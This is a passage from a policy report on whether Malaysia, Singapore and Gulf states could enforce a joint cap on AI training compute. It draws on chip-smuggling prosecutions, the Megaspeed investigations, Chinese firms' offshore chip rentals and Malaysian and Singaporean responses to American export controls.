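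The rule depends on a customer's nationality rather than the size of a training run. Under the remote-access control, a Chinese developer could rent slightly less than 12 million TPP without a licence, run the chips for a year and reach almost 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly ten times the largest run that MIRI's draft would allow. An American developer in the same building could rent far more chips and train a much larger model. A host's record under the rule is therefore no evidence of how it would treat an American tenant that broke a cap, or an American request for undeclared capacity. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might find such a request particularly hard to refuse because they depend on American military protection.

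Finally, the rule works by controlling the supply of American chips, so it would not cover a data centre filled with Chinese-made chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using some of Huawei's AI chips could break other American rules, but it cannot threaten to cut off a supply that comes from China. For now, Chinese providers have few chips to spare for export, so an operator in Johor that lost access to Nvidia chips would struggle to replace them. The operator may comply more because of that shortage than because it is willing to enforce limits, and its compliance could weaken as Chinese production grows. A joint cap would also count Chinese chips, and China would have to stop its manufacturers from supplying hosts that broke the cap.

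## Court cases and investigations of offshore computing for Chinese firms

Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips in South-East Asia, which was legal until the American rule of November 2026. American and Singaporean investigators also suspect that traders sent some of the region's chips on to China. Renting and re-export are easy to confuse because the same companies and data centres sometimes appear in reports about both.

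### Legal renting

The Wall Street Journal revealed INF Tech's chip rental in Indonesia in November 2025. The start-up was using the chips to train financial and scientific AI systems, according to Tan. The deal was legal then but would now need a licence, because the combined performance of 2,300 Blackwell chips is several times the 12 million TPP threshold.

Tan reports that two bigger Chinese companies, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, also trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other South-East Asian data centres. Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider followed in December 2025. At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this doesn't show that they got it. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably prefer third countries to the United States because American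 agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, a host that inspected its data centres closely would appeal to them less.

Little of this was secret from host governments. Alibaba publicly opened two data centres in Johor in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region*, 2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). The Malaysian government would find that estimate hard to check, because its rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia has stricter rules, which require its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

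### Chinese engineers in Malaysia

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China. If the operators had bought the chips lawfully, renting them out was probably legal under the American rules of the time.

Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), a reprinted AFP story, gives the official responses from Malaysia and China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It also said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, but that evading export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese firms to obey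 local law and opposed coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with China.

The Malaysian ministry was responding to a newspaper story about an event three months earlier. MIRI's draft would have required inspectors to approve any run above 10²² FLOP before it started.

### Singapore's server fraud case

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), Shanmugam said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that no foreign government had asked for it. The American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to firms in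 Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether they had then gone to another country.

Singapore prosecutors accuse three executives of the Singapore-based Aperia Group of conspiring to deceive Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. A fourth defendant, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, faces fraud charges over purchases from Supermicro. Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Chua reported in *Nvidia chips case* (2026) that prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026 and that the police barred the sale of a house worth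 about S$55 million.

In November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from an Aperia company. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

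The authorities have not published the number of chips. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 917 servers would contain about 7,300. If those were H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about four days.

The main offence in the case is lying to suppliers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). An exporter who declared that the servers were going to China might therefore have broken American law without breaking Singapore's. Prosecutors could act because they believed someone had made false statements.

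Malaysia opened its own investigation after press reports of Shanmugam's remarks. It involved the trade ministry, police, customs and the communications regulator, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*.

American prosecutors have pursued similar cases. In October 2026, they charged a California man with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). The same month, Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported a guilty plea in a $2.5 billion scheme. A co-founder of Supermicro denies the charges against him in that case.

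### Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliates

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and called the company the largest buyer in South-East Asia. At about $450,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy roughly 80,000 chips, but the true number could be quite different because prices vary and some of the money may have gone on networking equipment.

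Alibaba apparently used some of Megaspeed's chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*. Reuters later reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears in them often, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity until 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count the same chips more than once, and it doesn't show how many chips arrived.

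Whether these deals were legal depends on what Alibaba was paying for. Renting computing power at any scale was lawful at the time. But if Alibaba's deposits amounted to buying the chips, Megaspeed or its suppliers might have needed a licence under the 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered companies.

The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed helped chips reach China itself. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Huang's link to the site does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

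Reuters also found financing records in which companies tied to Huang's family and associates listed up to $270 million of servers in China. The records do not show whether the servers contained banned chips or how they entered the country, as China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) points out. One entry gives 1,024 chips a combined speed of 989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ each. That matches the H100, but also the H800, a version with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

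Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. The company says Huang left in August 2025. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. Tencent owns about 10 per cent of the company that developed the Shanghai data centre where many of the financed servers were listed, but says it has never done business with Megaspeed.

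### Two investigations of the same company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

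Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that the country's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed independently since February 2025, and learned only on the day of the visit, 24 June, that the United States was investigating it too.

Singapore's police took Huang's passport and tried to find out whether servers sent to Malaysia had gone elsewhere. They needed records from Supermicro, which gave them limited cooperation. Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, but says it received little. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a formal warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues,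 but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, Alibaba's Apex, and the Malaysian companies Speedmatrix and MSFusion. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say any had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them.

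The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and about two weeks after news broke of an affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that Washington was holding back more than a hundred other listings to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

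A host could reasonably conclude that the United States sometimes delays punishment to protect its relations with China. In the earlier model, this lowers the expected loss from being caught. That loss could also fall under a joint cap if either power chose not to expose a violation in order to protect the wider agreement.

Investors reacted faster. YTL Power, which owns the conglomerate's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), in the week after the scandal broke, according to Teoh. Bankers also said about half of the financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled. Another operator, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the Entity List action, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The imaginary operator in the earlier model stood to lose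 $400 million if caught. Doubt about one tenant cost YTL Power's shareholders about three times as much, so a listed company may have stronger reasons to avoid suspicious customers than the operator in the model.

### What the host governments knew

A government can consent to such dealings, tolerate them, not know about them or be unable to stop them. There is no public evidence that Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia consented to smuggling. Malaysia openly consented to Chinese firms renting computing power, which it had not promised to prevent.

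Journalists, tipsters and American agencies exposed most of the cases, with Singapore as a partial exception.

| Case | Host territory | Legal status at the time | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | Legal | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
| Chinese engineers | Malaysia | Probably legal | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
| Aperia servers | Singapore, Malaysia | Alleged fraud under Singapore law | Anonymous tip to Singapore's authorities |
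| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia | Renting legal; alleged diversion to China illegal under American law | American monitoring from 2024; separate Singaporean investigation from February 2025; journalists |

Malaysian agencies started none of these investigations. On 10 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no sign of Megaspeed moving chips out of Malaysia and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. Yet Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers in the fraud case. Anwar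 and Shanmugam may have been referring to different cases, or Singapore's earlier request may have been informal.

Malaysia knew by March 2025 that suspicious servers had entered the country, so complete ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Waiting for a formal request may reflect tolerance, since a government that doesn't investigate can truthfully say it has found nothing, or it may reflect a ministry that lacks investigators or a law requiring the right records. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but they could have known about the tenancy without knowing who was using its chips. The evidence supports fairly well the view that Malaysia tolerated renting, but it doesn't show whether the response to smuggling reflected tolerance or weak capacity.

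Singapore's problem was more clearly a lack of information. Its police could raid 22 places in a day and bring serious charges, but in Shanmugam's words, "we have no visibility beyond our borders". A cap like MIRI's would remove some of this difficulty by requiring a register of chips' serial numbers and approval for every movement of chips. With that in place, Singapore would not have had to depend on Supermicro's cooperation, or on American officials who were investigating the same company and had not told Singapore.

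### Cases that nobody has found

These are only the cases that someone discovered, and nobody knows what share of the total they represent. If investigators and journalists find half of all diversion schemes, the four known schemes would mean a total of eight, or forty if they find only a tenth. The United States and Singapore investigated Megaspeed independently, which suggests that very large buyers are fairly easy to notice. A company moving a few hundred chips would attract much less attention.

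The cases also depend on what investigators look for. American agencies look for chips going to China, and no rule has given anyone a reason to look for hidden computing capacity serving an American company. None of the cases centres on the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India, which could mean that less diversion happens there or that fewer police and reporters are looking for it.

The legal rentals are poor evidence that a state would hide computing power under a treaty. Operators took Chinese customers because it was profitable and legal, and their governments had not promised anyone to prevent it. A host that hid computing power under a cap would be breaking its own agreement, and the United States and China might both be ready to punish it. The rentals do show that the data centres, contracts and customers are already in place, so a host that decided to supply undeclared capacity could leave some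 of its existing chips off the register without building anything new.

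## How Malaysia and Singapore have responded to American controls

In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. Seventeen months later, it was telling data-centre operators to follow American chip rules and refuse seven named companies. Singapore's stated policy barely changed in that time. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who commit fraud to get around them. Both governments have done much of what Washington wanted, but neither has the chip register or routine inspections that a cap would need.

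### Malaysia's export permits

American pressure on Malaysia became public in March 2025, when Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, said Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to the country, according to Fortune. He said the Americans wanted to ensure that servers reached their stated destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul and the digital minister formed a task force to tighten the rules on data centres.

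On 14 July, about a month after saying that AI servers were not controlled, the ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The announcement came nearly four months after the American request.

The legal text is narrower than the announcement. The ministry used the Strategic Trade Act, a 2010 law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' guide *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know or believe that someone may use the chips in work on such weapons, or in dealings with people who do that work. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. On a literal reading, a trader who sends H100s to a Chinese chatbot company and has no reason to suspect a link to weapons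 need not give notice. The firm thought it was unclear whether the ministry would demand notice in every case.

Exporters who knowingly break Malaysia's rule face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company can be fined up to RM20 million (about $5 million), roughly the price of eleven eight-chip servers. Only the prison sentence would do much to deter a trader moving hundreds of servers.

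The ministry presented the directive as a way to stop people evading controls on American chips, but its thresholds depend on a chip's performance, not its country of origin. Malaysia could therefore apply it to Huawei's chips too, as a joint cap would require.

The directive does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. Importers of AI chips need no licence, as Teoh reports, so the government has no licensing records from which to count the chips. Malaysian law also did not stop Chinese-owned data centres from importing American chips for use in the country, according to a September 2025 Reuters report carried by The Star, *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. American law already required a licence for such sales, but Malaysia did not add a check of its own.

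Malaysia had strong reasons to introduce the permits when it did. On 7 July 2025, Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods, and Bloomberg had just reported that Washington was drafting limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. The United States then set the tariff at 19 per cent and did not issue the chip limits that year. The permits may have helped, though several of Malaysia's neighbours got the same tariff.

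### Huawei's chips and the trade agreement

Malaysia had already backed away from a plan to use Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that Malaysia would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. BIS had issued its warning about Huawei's chips six days earlier. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, drew attention to the speech online. Within a day, Teo's office told Bloomberg it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, and gave no reason. The trade ministry then said the project belonged to a private company and had no government backing.

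Malaysia made the retraction quickly but gave up little by doing so, since Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips there. Private companies could also still install Chinese chips later. The retraction is better evidence that ministers wanted to avoid a public quarrel with Washington than that they had decided to keep Huawei out.

The trade agreement that Trump and Anwar signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 added commitments on economic security. The United States kept its 19 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods but exempted some products, and Malaysia accepted the commitments in return. If the United States restricted imports from a third country for security reasons and both governments shared the concern, Malaysia would adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree a timetable for one. Malaysia also undertook to cooperate on export controls for sensitive technology and to keep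 its companies from undermining American controls. Malaysian ministers argued that the wording about shared concerns left the decision with them.

These clauses soon lost much of their force. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose the tariffs that the agreement had reduced, so Malaysia had less reason to honour its side. In March, Johari Ghani, Zafrul's successor as trade minister, called the agreement null and void, but it is unclear whether either government formally ended it.

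In November 2026, Johari gave a different, commercial reason for following American chip rules. He said operators that wanted American chips had to accept American conditions, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). That reason would hold only while operators had no good alternative to American chips.

### Malaysia's orders of November 2026

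The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive put Malaysia under pressure again. On 12 November 2026, Johari said that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He could not see what law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report. He wanted to make sure that restricted chips entered Malaysia for use there and not for re-export. By that reasoning, Malaysia would have no reason to act against a company that kept its chips in Johor and rented them to Alibaba.

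Within a week, the government had become more active. Reuters reported on 18 November that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit. The next day, the deputy trade minister told Parliament that local agencies would check whether chips had left Malaysia after arriving and, if so, whether legally (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The article also links to a report that Malaysian police had been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025. Ministers may have been vague on purpose, or the police and the trade ministry may not have been sharing what they knew. Either would weaken a cap, because inspectors would not know which ministry to believe.

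The United States issued the new rule on 16 November. Two days later, Johari said data-centre operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements. He also asked American officials about licences and about the rules on serving third parties, which determine what customers many operators can keep.

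Johari was more cautious about past shipments. He said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports, and that he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. This standard is reasonable for a prosecution, but it leaves foreign governments to find the evidence. Under a cap like MIRI's, Malaysia would have to look for hidden chips without waiting for a complaint.

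Malaysia took the firmest step on 24 November, the day after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The trade ministry told MIDA, the government's investment agency, to instruct every operator not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them any services. The ministry said it would not let Malaysia become a conduit for evading export controls.

News reports disagree about how binding the notice was. The headline of Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls it an order, while CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes it as advice. The ministry threatened action against anyone who had broken the law, but it is unclear which Malaysian law would forbid an operator to serve a company on an American list. Most operators would probably still comply,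 because they could lose their supply of chips if they defied the notice.

### Singapore's policy on unilateral controls

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that Singapore expects companies to take other countries' export controls into account in their international business. It said the police will act if a company breaks Singaporean law by using fraud or dishonesty to get around those controls.

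This policy indirectly helps enforce American rules. As in the server cases, a buyer who lies to an American supplier can face up to 20 years in prison. The policy applies only when someone deceives the supplier, so it would not cover a buyer whose supplier knew where the chips were going.

Singapore has good reasons for refusing to enforce foreign rules directly. If it enforced American chip controls directly, it would find it harder to refuse a Chinese request to enforce controls on rare earths. About 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Large Chinese firms, including Alibaba, also have offices there. Many of these companies chose Singapore because they expected its courts and officials to treat them alike, whichever country they came from.

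Singapore has gone further when it thought its own interests required it. Within ten days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it announced a ban on exports to Russia of military goods and many kinds of electronics and computers, without waiting for a UN resolution. Its ministers argued that small states could not accept that a larger neighbour had a right to invade. Singapore can therefore restrict trade in computing equipment quickly and on its own authority. However, it treated the invasion as a threat to a principle its own survival depends on, and a limit on AI training might not seem as urgent.

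Singapore has cooperated with Washington mostly by letting American officials do their own checking. When BIS officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025, they looked at goods, documents and the company's compliance with end-use rules (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The Ministry of Home Affairs describes this check as voluntary. On 17 November 2026, the day after the new American rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate further checks. A week later, he said the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

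Singapore gives up relatively little by providing such help because few of the chips it trades arrive there. According to 2025 figures reported by Tham, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of its chips. If prices are similar, about one in 22 chips sold through Singapore stays in the country. The prime minister thought Singapore could manage the rule's effect on chips passing through, and was more concerned about its effect on chips that companies in Singapore use.

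These figures also show that Singapore's records could be its most useful contribution under a cap. A register of chips on its territory would be short, but its sales invoices, customs declarations and company records could help inspectors trace far more chips elsewhere. Singapore would have to share those records with the United States, China and Malaysia, where many of the servers go.

### Legal powers a cap would need

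The table compares the powers a cap like MIRI's would require with those each government is known to have. Many of the existing powers serve other purposes, such as preventing fraud or controlling weapons.

| Power | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | No register; a proposed law would ask new applicants how many GPUs they are bringing in | No known general duty to register AI chips |
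| Control movements of chips | No import licence; export notice if there is a suspected link to weapons; no known control within the country | Customs declarations; permits for listed strategic goods; fraud charges for lying to suppliers |
| Inspect sites | Officials visit data centres as part of regular monitoring; no known routine check of what chips are doing | Police can search premises when investigating a crime; the 2025 American check was voluntary |
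| Identify tenants | Operators need not disclose who uses their chips | Police can seek records when investigating a crime; no known routine duty to disclose |

On 19 October 2026, before the Nvidia scandal, Malaysia's economy ministry said that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill would go to the cabinet in 2027. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026), the bill aims to manage energy and water and ensure that investments benefit the local economy. On 12 November, Johari said that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. He may have meant the same bill with chips added.

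Under Johari's proposal, anyone applying to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs (AI chips) it would bring in. This would be a useful start, but it would not cover data centres already running, which would hold most of the chips when a cap began. It would also identify operators but not their customers. In the earlier Johor example, the government would learn about the Singaporean operator and perhaps its chips, but not about the Shanghai company training the model.

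Malaysian officials can collect detailed information when they have their own reasons. In 2024, the state of Johor set up a committee to vet data centres' use of water and power. By late that year, it had rejected about 30 per cent of applications, according to The Star, though the approval rate rose as applicants learned what the committee wanted. Johor could use the same process to ask about chips and tenants. Johor's vetting is a more encouraging sign for a cap than the notice about seven companies, because officials had to examine projects and turn investors away.

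Singapore could probably write the necessary rules faster than Malaysia. Its governing party holds nearly all the seats in Parliament, and the government already decides who may build new data centres, so it could make chip reporting a condition of approval. It would need a separate rule for existing data centres and another for routine inspections, because the police can currently search a data centre only if they suspect a crime.

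### What the two governments got in return

Singapore mainly wanted information and a dependable supply of chips. Its police had asked the United States for help with Supermicro, but the prime minister said "not all of it was forthcoming". The digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised the Megaspeed case at a senior-level meeting in Washington on 12–13 November 2026, after which both sides promised to keep talking (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). On 17 November, Teo met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

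On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the United States was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). But Garekar (2026) notes in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that Washington had recently placed Singapore on its list of countries with a higher risk of diversion.

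Helberg's offer could become valuable if the United States lets Singapore help write the standard and then gives faster licences to data centres that meet it. Singaporean companies would know the requirements early, and Malaysian operators might have to meet rules that Singapore helped write. A cap could build on such a standard if China accepted the standard, but Beijing would probably object if "trusted" meant having no Chinese customers.

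Malaysia sought lower tariffs in 2025 and clear rules in 2026. Johari tried to present the new American rule as good for business, saying it would give investors "clear direction". Malaysia had required export permits, and Singapore's police had done considerably more, but both countries were still on the same list. If a host government expected the United States to treat careful and careless enforcement alike, it would have little reason to be careful. Before admitting inspectors under a cap, Malaysia or Singapore might reasonably ask for a written promise of chips, conditional on its own enforcement record.

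### How China and Chinese investors reacted

China publicly blamed Washington for the November rule and did not criticise the host countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both ministries spoke on 17 November, a day before Johari told operators to comply and a week before the notice about the seven companies, so their statements are poor evidence of what Beijing thought about Malaysia's cooperation.

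China was more critical of Malaysia over the trade agreement than over the export permits. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" about parts of the text and urged Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. Beijing may object more strongly to a general promise to follow American restrictions than to a narrow measure such as the permits. Malaysia could conclude that it is safer to help Washington case by case and sign as little as possible. Under a joint cap, signing would be the safer choice, because China would also be asking Malaysia to sign.

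Chinese companies, including Alibaba, kept investing in Malaysia after the 2025 permits. Some companies had already restructured. GDS, one of China's biggest data-centre operators, gradually reduced its stake in its overseas business, which became an independent company called DayOne in January 2025. DayOne's chief executive said the company had always intended to separate. Lee Ting Han, who coordinates data-centre development for Johor, thought Chinese firms were "rebranding" to attract a wider range of customers because they understood the trade tension.

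Changes like this would complicate a cap that treated chips differently according to their owner's nationality, because a company can reduce its formal ties to China while keeping the same buildings, chips and perhaps customers.

The November rule affected investors more than Malaysia's own permits did. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had not left Johor but had become more selective. He thought projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply with American rules, could struggle to get funding. According to Teoh, bankers with stalled deals expected to wait up to six months for clarity from Washington. One executive at a Malaysian investment bank said no lender would finance a company once the United States had begun to investigate it.

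Malaysian operators may therefore fear their banks more than their government. Inspectors under a joint cap could use this by publicly naming any operator that had hidden chips. Lenders might then stop financing it long before a Malaysian court heard the case. Public naming would be less effective against a state-backed project that could borrow from a sovereign wealth fund or Chinese banks.

### Whether compliance would carry over to a joint cap

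Both governments acted within days in November 2026, when only a statement or a notice was needed. Malaysia has been much slower to write new rules. Its export directive took four months, and its data-centre bill will not reach the cabinet until 2027. At that pace, Malaysia would probably miss the 120-day deadline in MIRI's draft unless it had passed a suitable law beforehand.

Malaysia's own measures have cost it little so far. Export permits do not affect chips that stay in the country, and the notice of 24 November covered only seven companies. Operators could lose far more under the American rule, up to 0.7 GW of business if the industry's estimate of the Chinese share is right. The actual loss should be smaller, because some customers will fall below the rule's threshold or qualify for its exemption. Washington had already imposed the rule when Johari told operators to comply, so his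 instruction is weak evidence of how much Malaysia would give up by choice.

Singapore seems to have acted more voluntarily than Malaysia, which usually acted after the United States had made a demand or threatened a penalty. Singapore's police opened their investigation without a foreign request, though they still faced American pressure. Fortune reported that American officials were examining whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore.

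Chinese support for a cap would remove one obstacle to enforcing it in Malaysia and Singapore. Malaysia has long held that it recognises only UN sanctions, and its home minister repeated this to visiting US Treasury officials in May 2024, when they raised the trade in Iranian oil. For chips, ministers got around this position by presenting American rules as conditions that companies accept when they buy American goods. Malaysia would not need that argument for a cap it had signed. Singapore's policy is not to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so it could enforce an agreement it had joined without abandoning that policy.

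Malaysia has told operators to obey American rules about Chinese customers, but it has never asked an American cloud company to prove that it was not training too large a model. A cap would require Malaysia to inspect American data centres too, and the companies could respond by building their next ones elsewhere. Malaysia's conduct since 2025 does not show how it would react to that threat.

Singapore would probably enforce a joint cap more readily than Malaysia because it has fewer chips to inspect and more to lose from a reputation for cheating. It could offer China the same access it has offered the United States, and let inspectors from both countries do much of the checking. But it would need to make voluntary checks compulsory and look harder at companies that are registered in Singapore but keep their chips abroad. If China signed the cap but secretly wanted more capacity, such a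 company would be a convenient way to buy chips.

A better test of Malaysia will come on 17 February 2027, when its operators must have American licences for large existing Chinese customers. The trade ministry could then ask each operator which customers it had kept and check the answers against site visits and power use. This would be the first time the ministry had collected the kind of information needed to enforce a cap. If it left the checking to BIS and Nvidia, Malaysian data centres might still comply, but the government would be no better prepared to enforce a cap.

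## How the UAE and Saudi Arabia have dealt with both powers

In July 2026, the United States let selected organisations in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a licence, four months before it put Malaysia and Singapore on its list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had cut its ties with Chinese technology firms. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, but it is also building large data centres with American chips.

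*AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes Emirati and Saudi spending on AI as a hedge against declining revenue and influence from crude oil. The two governments could offer Washington cheap energy, a great deal of money and, once the war with Iran began, military help. By early 2026, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Pledges that large probably cover many years and include some money that the three countries would have invested anyway.

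### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42, founded in 2018, is the UAE's main AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* notes that reports in 2022 claimed G42 was transferring advanced American chips to China, some of which had allegedly helped to improve Chinese missiles. If the reports were right, the supplier was a company close to the country's rulers, whereas the suspects in the South-East Asian cases are private traders.

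The US government pressed G42 to cut ties with its Chinese partners. G42 said it would remove Huawei equipment from its facilities and sell its investments in Chinese companies. In return, the Biden administration approved Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, which the companies announced in April 2024. An opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week lists ByteDance, TikTok's owner, among the holdings G42 sold.

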